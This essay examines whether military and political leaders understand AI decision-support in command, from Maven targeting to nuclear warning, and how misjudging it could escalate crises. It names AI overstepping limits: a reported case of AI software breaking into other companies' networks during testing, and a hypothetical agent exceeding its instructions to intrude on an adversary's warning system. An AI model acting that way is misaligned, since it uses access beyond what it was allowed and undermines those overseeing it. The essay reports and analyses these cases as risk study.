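# Do military and political leaders understand how much AI in command is safe?

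## Where AI enters military command, and how crises escalate

Military command means finding out what is happening, deciding what to do about it and getting forces to do it. Staff officers do most of this work for the commander, but software has taken over a growing part of it since 2017, when the US Department of Defense began using artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone video in Project Maven. Armed forces now use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans, and analysts have begun to run exercises on its use in the warning systems behind nuclear decisions. Most of these tools are decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions that a human may accept or reject. Their safety depends partly on what that human knows about the software, and partly on what the generals and ministers who approved it know.

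### One decision, from sensor to political leader

Suppose two states dispute a border, and one moves a column of missile launchers out of its garrison. The other state's headquarters has to detect the column, connect the sighting with other reports, judge what the movement means, choose a response and carry it out. AI can be used at each of these steps, but the grounds for trusting it differ considerably from one step to the next.

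Detection is the oldest use. A drone or satellite records vehicles, and a computer-vision model (software trained to recognise objects in images) draws a box around each one and labels it. Detection models are attractive because of the volume of images they can process. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite operator, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's satellite images. Detection is also the easiest use to check, since the analyst can look at the picture, but its accuracy varies with conditions. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reports that soldiers saw a detection algorithm get worse as the weather changed and asked its developers to improve it.

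The next step, fusion, combines the detection with radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports, so staff see one column on one map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Errors are harder to spot at this step because when two accurate reports are wrongly matched, neither looks odd on its own.

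Someone then has to judge what the column is for. It could be on exercise, bluffing, or an hour away from an attack. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. For predictions about people, analysts lack both accurate models and direct observations, so no system can remove all uncertainty about a question such as what the enemy will do. A photograph can't settle what the column is for, so an officer who doubts a machine's assessment of intent has little to check it against except another assessment.

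The staff now offers the commander alternative plans, called courses of action: move a battery, jam the column's radios, or strike the column. Software can test these plans against fuel, range and available forces, and rank them. The commander may choose some of them alone. A strike across an international border will usually need approval from a minister, prime minister or president. By the time the decision reaches them, the drone's picture has been summarized in a line of a briefing.

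In the last stage, execution, the order goes down to a firing unit, software helps match a weapon to the target, and sensors record the damage. Staff can correct a wrong label or discard a bad plan before this stage, but they cannot undo a missile strike.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System now covers nearly all of these steps. The US government owns it and the data company Palantir develops it, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Possible targets appear on the user's screen inside yellow boxes. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a box, compares the weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike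 and watches the result. An algorithm can recommend and rank the weapons. The software also sends the request through the chain of command for approval, so humans still make decisions, but they do so inside one program.

CSIS singles out one comparison as the most striking public measure of the labour this saves. Using Maven in exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Probasco describes the Iraq cell as widely thought the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team based the comparison on interviews and on watching the programme at work, and left out operational detail because the system is in service. The comparison also sets results from exercises against those from a war. It is good evidence that Maven saves labour, but it doesn't show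 how often either cell chose the wrong target.

Army leaders hope to go further, to a thousand decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Maven has spread quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A year later Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the number above 50,000 in *Written Statement for the Record*. Stanley's position makes this figure more reliable than the 80,000 that CSIS extrapolated from Palantir's claims about growth. According to Stanley, users range from operators in the field to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President. US forces used Maven in the 2026 war against Iran, and every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has had access since October 2026.

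NATO picked Maven in spring 2025, as Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported. The alliance's version reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and NATO's security board has cleared it for the classified network. It can run AI models from several companies, including France's Mistral and Meta of the United States. NATO had more than 50 applications built on it in 2025, according to the officer in charge, whom Rozouvan cites in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. By November 2026, everyone in Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's operations, could use it.

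### Language models on the staff

A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can answer questions, draft documents and give advice. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform of such models, with Google's Gemini in December 2025, and had added ChatGPT and Grok by September 2026. Stanley counted 1.2 million users in May. Much of the models' work is paperwork, such as searching the US Code or summarising documents. Maven uses such models for work closer to military decisions. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the programme, told Manson that they can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

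In June 2026 the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025, added a set of AI agents called Agent Network. These programs carry out a series of steps without a prompt for each one. They continuously scan intelligence and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

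In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and assessors rated 97 percent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were rated viable. Richards and Arrington (2026) caution in *The Machine Staff* that the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand and that the trial lasted only two weeks. "Viable" also meant only that a plan could work with the fuel and forces at hand, which is the physical side of CSET's distinction. An earlier article in Military Strategy Magazine, drawing on experiments at the US Army War College, expressed doubt that the language models then available were suited to planning at the higher levels of command, where a plan depends more on how the opponent interprets it.

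### Nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and pass orders to nuclear forces. American NC3 comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It must ensure both that an authorised order gets through and that nothing else sets off a launch.

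Nuclear command follows the same sequence as the border example, with far more at stake. Harvey (2019) lists its functions in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*. Sensors detect and characterise an attack, clearly and in time. The President confers with senior advisers, including the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. An authenticated message carries the decision to the forces, and commanders keep control of whatever forces survive. According to a Department of Defense handbook, the advisers brief the President on the chance that nuclear weapons would achieve the aim, and on the diplomatic and legal consequences. Only the President can authorise nuclear use, and the advisers must then transmit and carry out the order (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024).

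Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019) warned that little is understood about how several of them would interact in a conflict. AI could enter nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) well before the launch order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), written to prepare for exercises on AI in NC3, covers the warning, the advice and the choice of targets, all of which come before the order. A President who keeps sole authority to order a launch may still depend on software for every fact used in that decision.

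### How a crisis grows

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a significant line. The two sides may draw these lines in different places.

Deliberate escalation happens when a government knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain. In the First World War, Germany let its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction, hoping to cripple the British war economy, but the attacks brought the United States into the war instead. Unintended escalation happens when a conflict grows in scale or violence although no leader chose that outcome, and it takes two forms.

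Accidental escalation starts with an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid helped lead Germany to bomb British cities for months. Every step after the first was deliberate, as is typically the case. If a leader deliberately retaliates after a false alarm from a faulty sensor, the escalation is still accidental because it began with the fault.

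Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately takes a step without realising that the other will see it as crossing a line. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles in that conflict before, saw their use as a major escalation. A program that ranked the available weapons by time, distance and fuel could have made the same choice. Threats do not prevent this kind of escalation, because the side that causes it does not know it is crossing a line.

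Truly inadvertent wars are rare, and few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, according to an October 2024 commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank. This tempers the more alarming scenarios, but the same commentary acknowledges that incidents can still escalate a crisis. When tension is high, leaders may also be readier to launch missiles on apparently credible signs of an attack, according to a RAND study on the site of Russia Matters, a Harvard project. A false alarm is therefore more dangerous during a crisis, when leaders are more likely to believe it.

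### What a leader would have to know

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. The value of that approval depends on how the person treats the machine's output. Automation bias is relying on the output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting output that is accurate enough to use. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. Suppose a detector is right 95 times in 100 on clear days and 70 times in 100 in fog. An officer with calibrated trust relies on it in clear weather and double-checks it in fog, which requires knowing both numbers. Those numbers can only come from test and evaluation, which measures how a system performs and fails under realistic conditions, both before and during use.

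Understanding the appropriate role of AI in command means knowing which tasks can rely on it, at which level of command, how much time is needed to check the output, and how reversible the outcome must be. A supply estimate that staff can correct the next day differs from a missile warning that gives a president minutes to respond, even if the same model produced both. A knowledge gap is the difference between what a decision-maker believes about a system's abilities and limits and what is true of them. It can lead to too much trust or too little. Briefings cannot close this gap if nobody has measured how well the system performs the task.

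Three groups can have such a gap in understanding, and people often treat evidence about one as evidence about another. For example, an experiment on lieutenants using a target-recognition tool is weak evidence about a defence minister, because the groups use AI differently. Operators accept or reject single outputs, perhaps hundreds in a day, which gives them a chance to learn where the software fails. Senior officers decide which headquarters use it, for what, and with how many people checking. Political leaders approve the policy and the largest uses of force, and may not see a system's output until a crisis in which it matters.

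Even officers close to the subject differ on how well NATO understands military AI. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of a NATO headquarters that was about to receive Maven, told Janes, a defence publisher, in March 2026 that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". In November Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, told Forces News in *Melting the frozen middle* that the generals and admirals "get it" and that the resistance comes from the middle ranks. He said they understand that NATO needs to start using these tools. A general can be right about that without knowing in what weather the detections fail.

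## The case that leaders misjudge AI and could escalate a crisis by mistake

Ignorance of that kind does little harm outside a crisis. The case that it could widen a war starts with Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, who argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders act on the world as they perceive it, and that their errors follow patterns. They fit ambiguous news to what they already expect, and they take the other side's conduct to be more planned and centrally directed than it is. In a later essay on war, Jervis used "misperception" broadly, to cover wrong inferences from evidence, wrong estimates of an action's consequences, and wrong guesses about how others will respond. Such errors can lead a government into a war that it would have avoided had it read the other side correctly, though governments that understand each other perfectly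 well can also fight because their aims conflict.

Beliefs about weapons can mislead in the same way. Machine guns and trenches favoured the defender in 1914, but as Jervis pointed out, European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would gain a large advantage. They hurried because of this belief, and their armies had planned around it.

Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, make a similar argument about AI in their foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues. They argue that officials' beliefs about AI matter as much as its abilities. An official who misjudges it may rely on it too heavily in one area and dismiss it in another. Reiner and Shanahan do not mention Jervis, and they write about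 national security in general, but together the two arguments imply that a leader in a crisis can now misperceive the adversary, their own side's AI, and the adversary's AI.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives a reason to expect that people will trust AI too much at first. New technologies often go through a period of hype, when people overestimate how effective they are and stop looking for mistakes. Later, people can come to distrust a tool that has become reliable. Overconfidence could do far more harm with an algorithm that identifies missile launches and has had too little data to learn from than with a calculator used to split a restaurant bill.

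Misjudging AI can escalate a crisis even if no machine has the authority to launch weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement on nuclear launches, and cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi. The errors discussed here happen before any launch order and can lead to a wider conflict in five ways.

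### A false warning that leaders believe

In this invented example, a warning system repeatedly checks its sensors for signs of an attack. It raises the alarm 99 times in 100 when an attack is under way, and once in every 1,000 checks when there is none. A minister hears that the system is "99% accurate", and one night the alarm sounds. How likely is it that the country is under attack?

The minister cannot work this out from those two numbers. The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Call that chance *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

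P(attack, given an alarm) = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

In a quiet period, the chance of an attack at each check might be 1 in 100,000. Ten million checks would then include about 100 attacks. The system would catch 99 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. In a severe crisis, the chance might be 1 in 1,000. Over the same number of checks, the same system would catch 9,900 of 10,000 attacks and raise 9,990 false alarms, so about half of its alarms would be real.

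A minister who takes "99% accurate" to mean that an alarm is 99% certain to be real has confused the chance that an attack triggers an alarm with the chance that an alarm signals an attack. In the quiet period, that mistake overstates the chance of an attack a hundredfold. "Accurate" can also mean the share of all checks that the system gets right. By that measure this system scores 99.9%, but a broken one that never raises an alarm would score 99.999%.

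Both rates are uncertain. There is no large record of nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated ones, which Horowitz thinks makes an accident or a hidden flaw more likely. The false-alarm rate could also rise in a crisis, when there are more exercises, more aircraft in the air and more jamming. If it rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, an alarm during the severe crisis would be right about 9% of the time instead of half, and a leader who had only peacetime figures could not know this.

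A sensible leader would check the alarm against a second system. If that system is independent, equally accurate and also signals an attack, the chance of a real attack in the quiet period rises from 1% to about 91%. If it learned from the same data as the first, and so tends to make the same mistakes, its agreement may add almost nothing. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which armed forces come to depend on similar models and lose the variety of views that lets someone notice what the models miss. They do not measure this effect, but the arithmetic supports their argument. A leader who hears that three systems agree needs to know whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

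At one check an hour, the imaginary system would produce about nine false alarms a year, and its crew would soon learn to doubt it. An alarm that the crew passes on to the president despite those doubts therefore deserves more weight than the 1% suggests. How much more depends on what the crew checked, which the president may not know. Retaliating against an attack that never happened would be accidental escalation.

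The closest thing to a real case came in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, and involved an intelligence report rather than a missile warning. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report circulated across the US military which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts from CNN's reporting that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce it. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The report was "entirely false", a phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", a remark repeated by Ruberry (2026)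 in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*.

This is better evidence than any thought experiment, because a model produced a falsehood, a person passed it on, and a large organisation believed it enough to plan the use of force. Biddle stresses that this happened under direct human supervision. Still, the account rests on unnamed sources, and "almost" is one source's estimate. Nobody knows how China would have responded to an interception. Human analysts also write false reports, and a single case cannot show whether the model makes such reports more common.

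An error like this would matter most in nuclear warning, where the rules are hard to find. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Politico in 2025 that the Pentagon had "no standing guidance, as far as we can tell" on whether and how to bring AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* reports the remark and a senior official's reply that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons. That reply doesn't resolve Wolfsthal's concern, because a human can control the weapons without knowing how often the warnings are wrong. The Federation's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes stricter oversight wherever a system's failure could directly affect escalation.

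### Less time to check

Many of those who fear AI in command fear it mainly because it could leave less time to check alarms. An alarm that is right 1% of the time is fairly harmless if somebody has an hour to look into it. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argue in a 2025 paper that even AI outside the nuclear forces could shorten that time. By speeding up threat detection and the coordination of responses, it may push political and military leaders to react faster and so raise the risk of miscalculation.

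Competition makes the problem worse. If one army adopts software that finds and strikes targets sooner, its rival would have less warning of an attack, so it may speed up its own systems or loosen the rules on who must approve a response. The first army then has less time too. Neither leader chose to have less time, and each may still assume they have as much as before the software arrived. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* links this to psychology, much as Jervis does, arguing that misperception in a crisis becomes more likely when technology compresses time and events depart from what people expected.

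The argument's weak point is its assumption that faster software leaves leaders with less time. Suppose a government has 20 minutes between the first detection and the last moment it can usefully respond. Its staff needs 12 minutes to analyse the data, which leaves the leader 8. Software then cuts the analysis to 2 minutes. If the deadline stays the same, the leader has 18 minutes and is far better off. If commanders use the gain to bring the deadline forward by 10 minutes, the leader is back to 8, and the staff has lost 10 minutes it used to spend comparing reports and arguing about them. The danger in that case is that the leader doesn't know this was when the staff found mistakes.

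*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists shorter decision time among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk and longer decision time for leaders among the ways it could lower it. The study drew on existing research and two one-day workshops with experts, so both points are informed opinion. The US Army's hope of making a thousand decisions an hour shows the pressure on targeting cells, but the claim that presidents and prime ministers will also have less time rests on argument.

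The argument is strongest where missiles have only a short distance to fly. SIPRI gives the example of India and Pakistan, neighbours whose leaders already have little time to decide. Software could save them only a few minutes, and losing two or three would matter.

Haste can cause either form of unintended escalation. The escalation is accidental if leaders respond to a sensor fault that a longer check would have exposed, and inadvertent if they don't take the time to consider how the other side would see their response.

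### A forecast of what the adversary will do

In the border dispute, a prime minister is now considering a strike on the neighbour's column of missile launchers and wants to know how the neighbour would react. A staff officer asks a language model, which estimates an 80% chance that the neighbour will protest but hold its fire. The prime minister orders the strike, and the neighbour fires back.

A forecaster can check an 80% forecast of rain by collecting all the days that had one and counting how many were wet. Nobody can do this for strikes on a nuclear-armed neighbour's launchers, because real crises are few and differ from one another. Wargames are an uncertain guide to what a frightened government would do, because the players risk nothing. The prime minister therefore doesn't know the model's error rate, and a meaningful one may not exist. CSET's caution about predicting people applies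 fully here, and a precise percentage makes it easy to overlook.

Some commanders apparently want such advice. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative at Stanford University, has tested how AI systems respond to wargames. In Politico's 2025 article "The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think", Schneider described hearing combatant commanders, the senior officers in charge of US forces in a region or for a function such as nuclear deterrence, ask for someone who could take a wargame's results and, in a crisis, tell them the solution based on the AI's interpretation. Schneider said of the models: "It’s almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." If that is right, the models' errors would tend toward escalation, and a commander who relied on their advice would drift the same way.

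Schneider's account of the commanders is the most direct testimony this side of the debate offers about what senior officers believe, but it is an anecdote. Schneider names no commander, and a wish voiced in conversation doesn't show that an officer would use such a tool in a crisis. The commanders may have only wanted a quick way to search old wargames and worded the request carelessly.

Other writers reach the same worry by reasoning. According to SIPRI, opaque recommendations from decision-support systems can bias a decision-maker towards acting. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) foresees a crisis of overconfidence as AI enters nuclear affairs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* is more even-handed. It warns that armed forces can grow overconfident when they expect too much of a new technology, but it also describes a lot of hype both for and against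 using language models to advise senior officials.

Escalation along this pathway is inadvertent. But if the prime minister read "80%", thought hard about the other 20% and went ahead anyway, that would be a gamble and closer to deliberate escalation.

Forecasting software could also prevent this kind of mistake. A tool that flagged the first use of a weapon in a conflict might have made the NATO planners who chose cruise missiles in Bosnia hesitate. McDonnell and colleagues list analysis, planning and decision support among the uses that could raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on who uses them and for what. The pessimistic case depends on a leader relying on the tool for an answer when it should be used to raise questions.

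### An act that nobody ordered

Leaders can misjudge an adversary's actions as well as their own side's software. Jervis observed that they tend to assume an adversary's government decided whatever its forces do. That assumption becomes less reliable as states give more tasks to AI.

Suppose that during a crisis, an AI agent that a rival's military uses to probe networks exceeds its instructions and breaks into a system that carries warning data. The victim's technicians trace the intrusion, and to their president the obvious explanation is that the rival wants to blind them before an attack. The president does not know that no human chose the target, and the rival's leaders may not know either, at least for the first few hours. When they find out and explain that the software malfunctioned, the president has little reason to believe them, because an aggressor would say the same thing.

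The first part of this scenario, in which an AI system does something its developers did not expect, has already happened outside the armed forces. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their software broke into other corporations' networks during internal testing. Biddle compares these incidents to a guided missile veering off course after launch, and thinks it is a mistake to read intentions into them. A government under threat might make that mistake about a rival's system. But these incidents involved companies in peacetime, and the companies admitted what had happened. The claim that a government could retaliate is supported only by argument.

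Leaders are likely to face more situations in which they could misjudge AI and escalate by mistake. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) describes China's armed forces as looking to integrate large language models across their command and intelligence infrastructure, and the United States is doing much the same. Each side will therefore have to interpret actions by AI systems it cannot inspect.

Chinese specialists themselves have doubts about these systems. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for a 2024 report and found defence experts describing several technical obstacles to the military use of AI. Scholars who write for journals may think differently from the officers who buy the systems, however, and the report does not show that China's leaders share these doubts or that the scholars all expect AI to escalate a crisis.

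The escalation is accidental if the rival's agent malfunctioned, and inadvertent if it did what its designers intended. The victim sees the same intrusion in both cases. Horowitz suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, to give governments a forum for sharing information about autonomous systems. This would make a true explanation of an intrusion easier to believe.

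### Conventional strikes that look nuclear

Armed forces often use the same equipment for conventional and nuclear purposes, which specialists call entanglement. SIPRI's examples include US early-warning satellites that detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, nuclear-capable US stealth bombers used for conventional strikes on ships, and Russia's Iskander system, whose short-range missiles may carry either kind of warhead.

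Suppose the launchers in the border column are this dual-purpose type. The targeting software puts them at the top of its list because they are valuable and within range. The commander approves a conventional strike, and the prime minister agrees after reading a line about "missile launchers" in a briefing. The neighbour's leaders see an attack on part of their nuclear force and have to decide whether to use the rest before they lose it. This escalation is inadvertent, because the prime minister did not know what the launchers meant to the other side or that the software had left this out of its ranking.

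Entanglement comes from hardware and would be dangerous even without AI. AI might add scale and confidence. A headquarters that can strike many more targets in a day has more chances to hit the wrong one. SIPRI also expects the danger to grow if AI makes an attack seem more likely to succeed, whether to the attacker or to the victim. The argument about beliefs is strongest here, because the danger can grow even if the software doesn't work, as long as the other side thinks it does.

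The same reasoning applies to finding nuclear weapons as to striking them. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that many sensors, AI to process their data, and precise conventional weapons could together threaten mobile nuclear launchers. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses a more distant prospect, that AI could make submarines easier to find. A government that believed its missiles or submarines had become easy to find would have reason to disperse them, let junior commanders order a launch, or fire early. Any of these steps would alarm its rival, which might have bought the sensors for another purpose.

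McDonnell and colleagues treat the difficulty of judging how AI shifts the military balance as a nuclear risk in itself, because leaders' choices depend on that judgement. They also assume that nuclear use would most likely arise from a major conventional war, which would make this pathway the most important to monitor. However, they reach no general answer on whether AI in non-nuclear forces will raise or lower the risk. Better target identification could keep a commander from hitting nuclear launchers by mistake, provided that someone has configured the software to identify them.

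### How likely is the whole chain?

The steps that could lead to escalation by mistake are not independent in a crisis. The tension that makes a false alarm believable also leaves less time to check it and makes an unexplained intrusion look like the start of an attack. If five steps were independent and each had an even chance, all five would happen about 3 times in 100, so it is fair to object that the more cinematic scenarios, which need many doubtful steps, are improbable. But multiplying peacetime odds in this way gives too low a figure for a crisis, although nobody can say by how much.

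AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* suggests that the fear of AI starting a nuclear war owes much to the movies. Films have paired AI with nuclear weapons since *The Invisible Boy* in 1957, and scores of research projects, funded by millions of dollars in grants, now study whether AI is prone to nuclear war. That origin would not make the fear unfounded, and the false-alarm arithmetic doesn't depend on who funds it. But Jervis's warning about people who fit ambiguous evidence to their expectations applies to researchers as much as to presidents.

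Horowitz's more damaging point is that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist, because states have only begun to bring AI into the nuclear domain. Horowitz adds that leaders who hear about the risks may become more careful. Reiner and Shanahan offer some support for this. They conclude from the survey that national security practitioners have largely judged AI's dangers correctly, and that institutions have failed to act on that judgement. If so, part of the problem among experts is inertia rather than misjudgement, though the same may not be true of the people those experts advise.

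Horowitz also predicts that the most dangerous misjudgements would come from states with vulnerable nuclear arsenals. A government that fears losing its forces in a first strike may want faster warning and a quicker response, even from AI systems it has barely tested. It has little reason to take such chances if it is confident that its forces would survive. Most of the testimony in this debate comes from the United States, which keeps much of its arsenal at sea, where it is very hard to find.

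## The case that leaders are already cautious and that holding AI back has costs

Some analysts think nearly every government will be careful with AI in nuclear command, because leaders want to keep the decision for themselves. A government that trusts its arsenal to survive a first strike can also wait for better software. Some also worry that armed forces will wait too long and suffer for it. The same people often hold both views, but the views conflict, because urging leaders to move faster means asking them to give up some of the caution that makes the first view reassuring.

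### Leaders who want to keep the decision

Most politicians are confident in their own judgement, and the commentary in AI Frontiers argues that leaders who would never let a machine pick a Supreme Court nominee will not let one decide on a nuclear strike. On this view, Biden and Xi easily agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons because neither had ever considered anything else. An elected leader who did consider giving AI control would face an unwilling public, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Armed forces also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war, because most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance.

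Authoritarian leaders may guard their control even more closely. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary, can order a nuclear launch. According to AI Frontiers, China's military wants AI so that Beijing can control operations more closely, and software that made its own choices would defeat that purpose. AI Frontiers also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That fits the argument, but the study covered published requests, and a military is unlikely to publish its most secret needs.

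Generals have similar instincts. Horowitz quotes Robin Rand, who led the US Air Force's nuclear forces in 2016, on why the new B-21 bomber should carry a crew: "I like the man in the loop".

But self-interest can also lead leaders to give AI more control. An autocrat who fears a coup may trust software more than soldiers, because any officer in the chain of command could refuse an order. Horowitz therefore expects some autocrats to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces. Soviet leaders guarded their power jealously, yet they may have arranged to give up launch authority in case they were killed. By most accounts, if the Soviet Union's Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass that authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, and it would have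 given the authority to people rather than to an algorithm.

A leader can also keep the power to decide but lose control over the information behind the decision. AI Frontiers is probably right that no president would blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. An AI-written summary is harder to resist, because it arrives before the leader has formed a judgement. Suppose the prime minister in the border dispute reads that the neighbour's missile column is "preparing to fire", but the software that wrote the line left out a notice it had processed about a scheduled exercise. The prime minister still makes the decision, but may order a strike because of that omission.

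### Doubt as a reason to wait

Horowitz suggests that the dangers of AI may make leaders careful, whereas many warnings about AI assume that leaders will hear about the dangers and press on regardless. His reasoning is that armed forces want their equipment to work and test it before they rely on it. In the US military, the fear that nobody can fully validate a critical system containing AI is already a major obstacle to adoption. A general who cannot find out how often a warning algorithm fails has a good professional reason not to use it.

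Horowitz argues that an algorithm can fail with no enemy involved, because its training data were too thin or because someone used it for a job it was not built to do. This is his reply to the objection that armed forces already run computer networks that they know hackers can break into. Those networks work well until somebody attacks them.

This kind of caution lasts only as long as leaders doubt the system. Horowitz expects the most danger when a system impresses people enough that they deploy it but still has serious flaws. By then, a leader may feel quite sure of it. Less mature software tends to stay in the laboratory, and more mature software fails less often.

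Doubt about a rival's AI can make a government less cautious with its own. The government can delay its own system until the tests are finished, but it cannot test its rival's and may assume the worst. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly came to believe in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. AI Frontiers points out that intelligence services could at least count bombers and missiles, while what an AI system can do is hard to measure.

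### More time to think

Leaders once had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons could cut that to less than ten, according to AI Frontiers, because they manoeuvre around sensors and come much closer before anyone detects them. Software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders back some of that time. Horowitz thinks this could ease the pressure on them and let them reason slowly instead of reacting. If so, a government that refuses such software leaves its leader with less time to decide.

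The best-known official advocate is General Anthony Cotton, who took over US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands American nuclear forces, in December 2022. In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) told information technology specialists that AI would improve decisions, but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* criticized his remarks for vague buzzwords and a lack of specifics.

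Three weeks later, in a public interview transcribed in CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), General Cotton described terabytes of data going to waste because staff could not get through them. He said AI could sort surveillance reports, keep track of the state of the forces and help with planning, and that a command that refused such help might as well move into a building with rotary phones. He was not exaggerating much, since parts of US nuclear command used floppy disks until 2019, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. Cotton also promised that STRATCOM would never have a "WOPR", the computer that almost starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

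Cotton had noticed the problem with machine-made summaries. The October speech called for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes", which presumably covers AI that influences a decision through the reports and systems feeding it. Cotton (2025), in *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, told senators that a human would stay in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. This is good evidence that the officer closest to the weapons understood where the danger lay, but weaker evidence about the people Cotton advised. Cotton told CSIS that many people did not understand strategic deterrence, and planned to spend six months of a final year in command explaining it to decision-makers, who probably need the software explained to them as well.

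If a president asked for a plan, Cotton would rather offer options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. The president could use the saved time to compare the options, or could give the order two hours earlier. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, US officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them, according to AI Frontiers. Faster planning would have helped President Kennedy only if his administration had still spent those days debating.

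### The debate over AI in nuclear command

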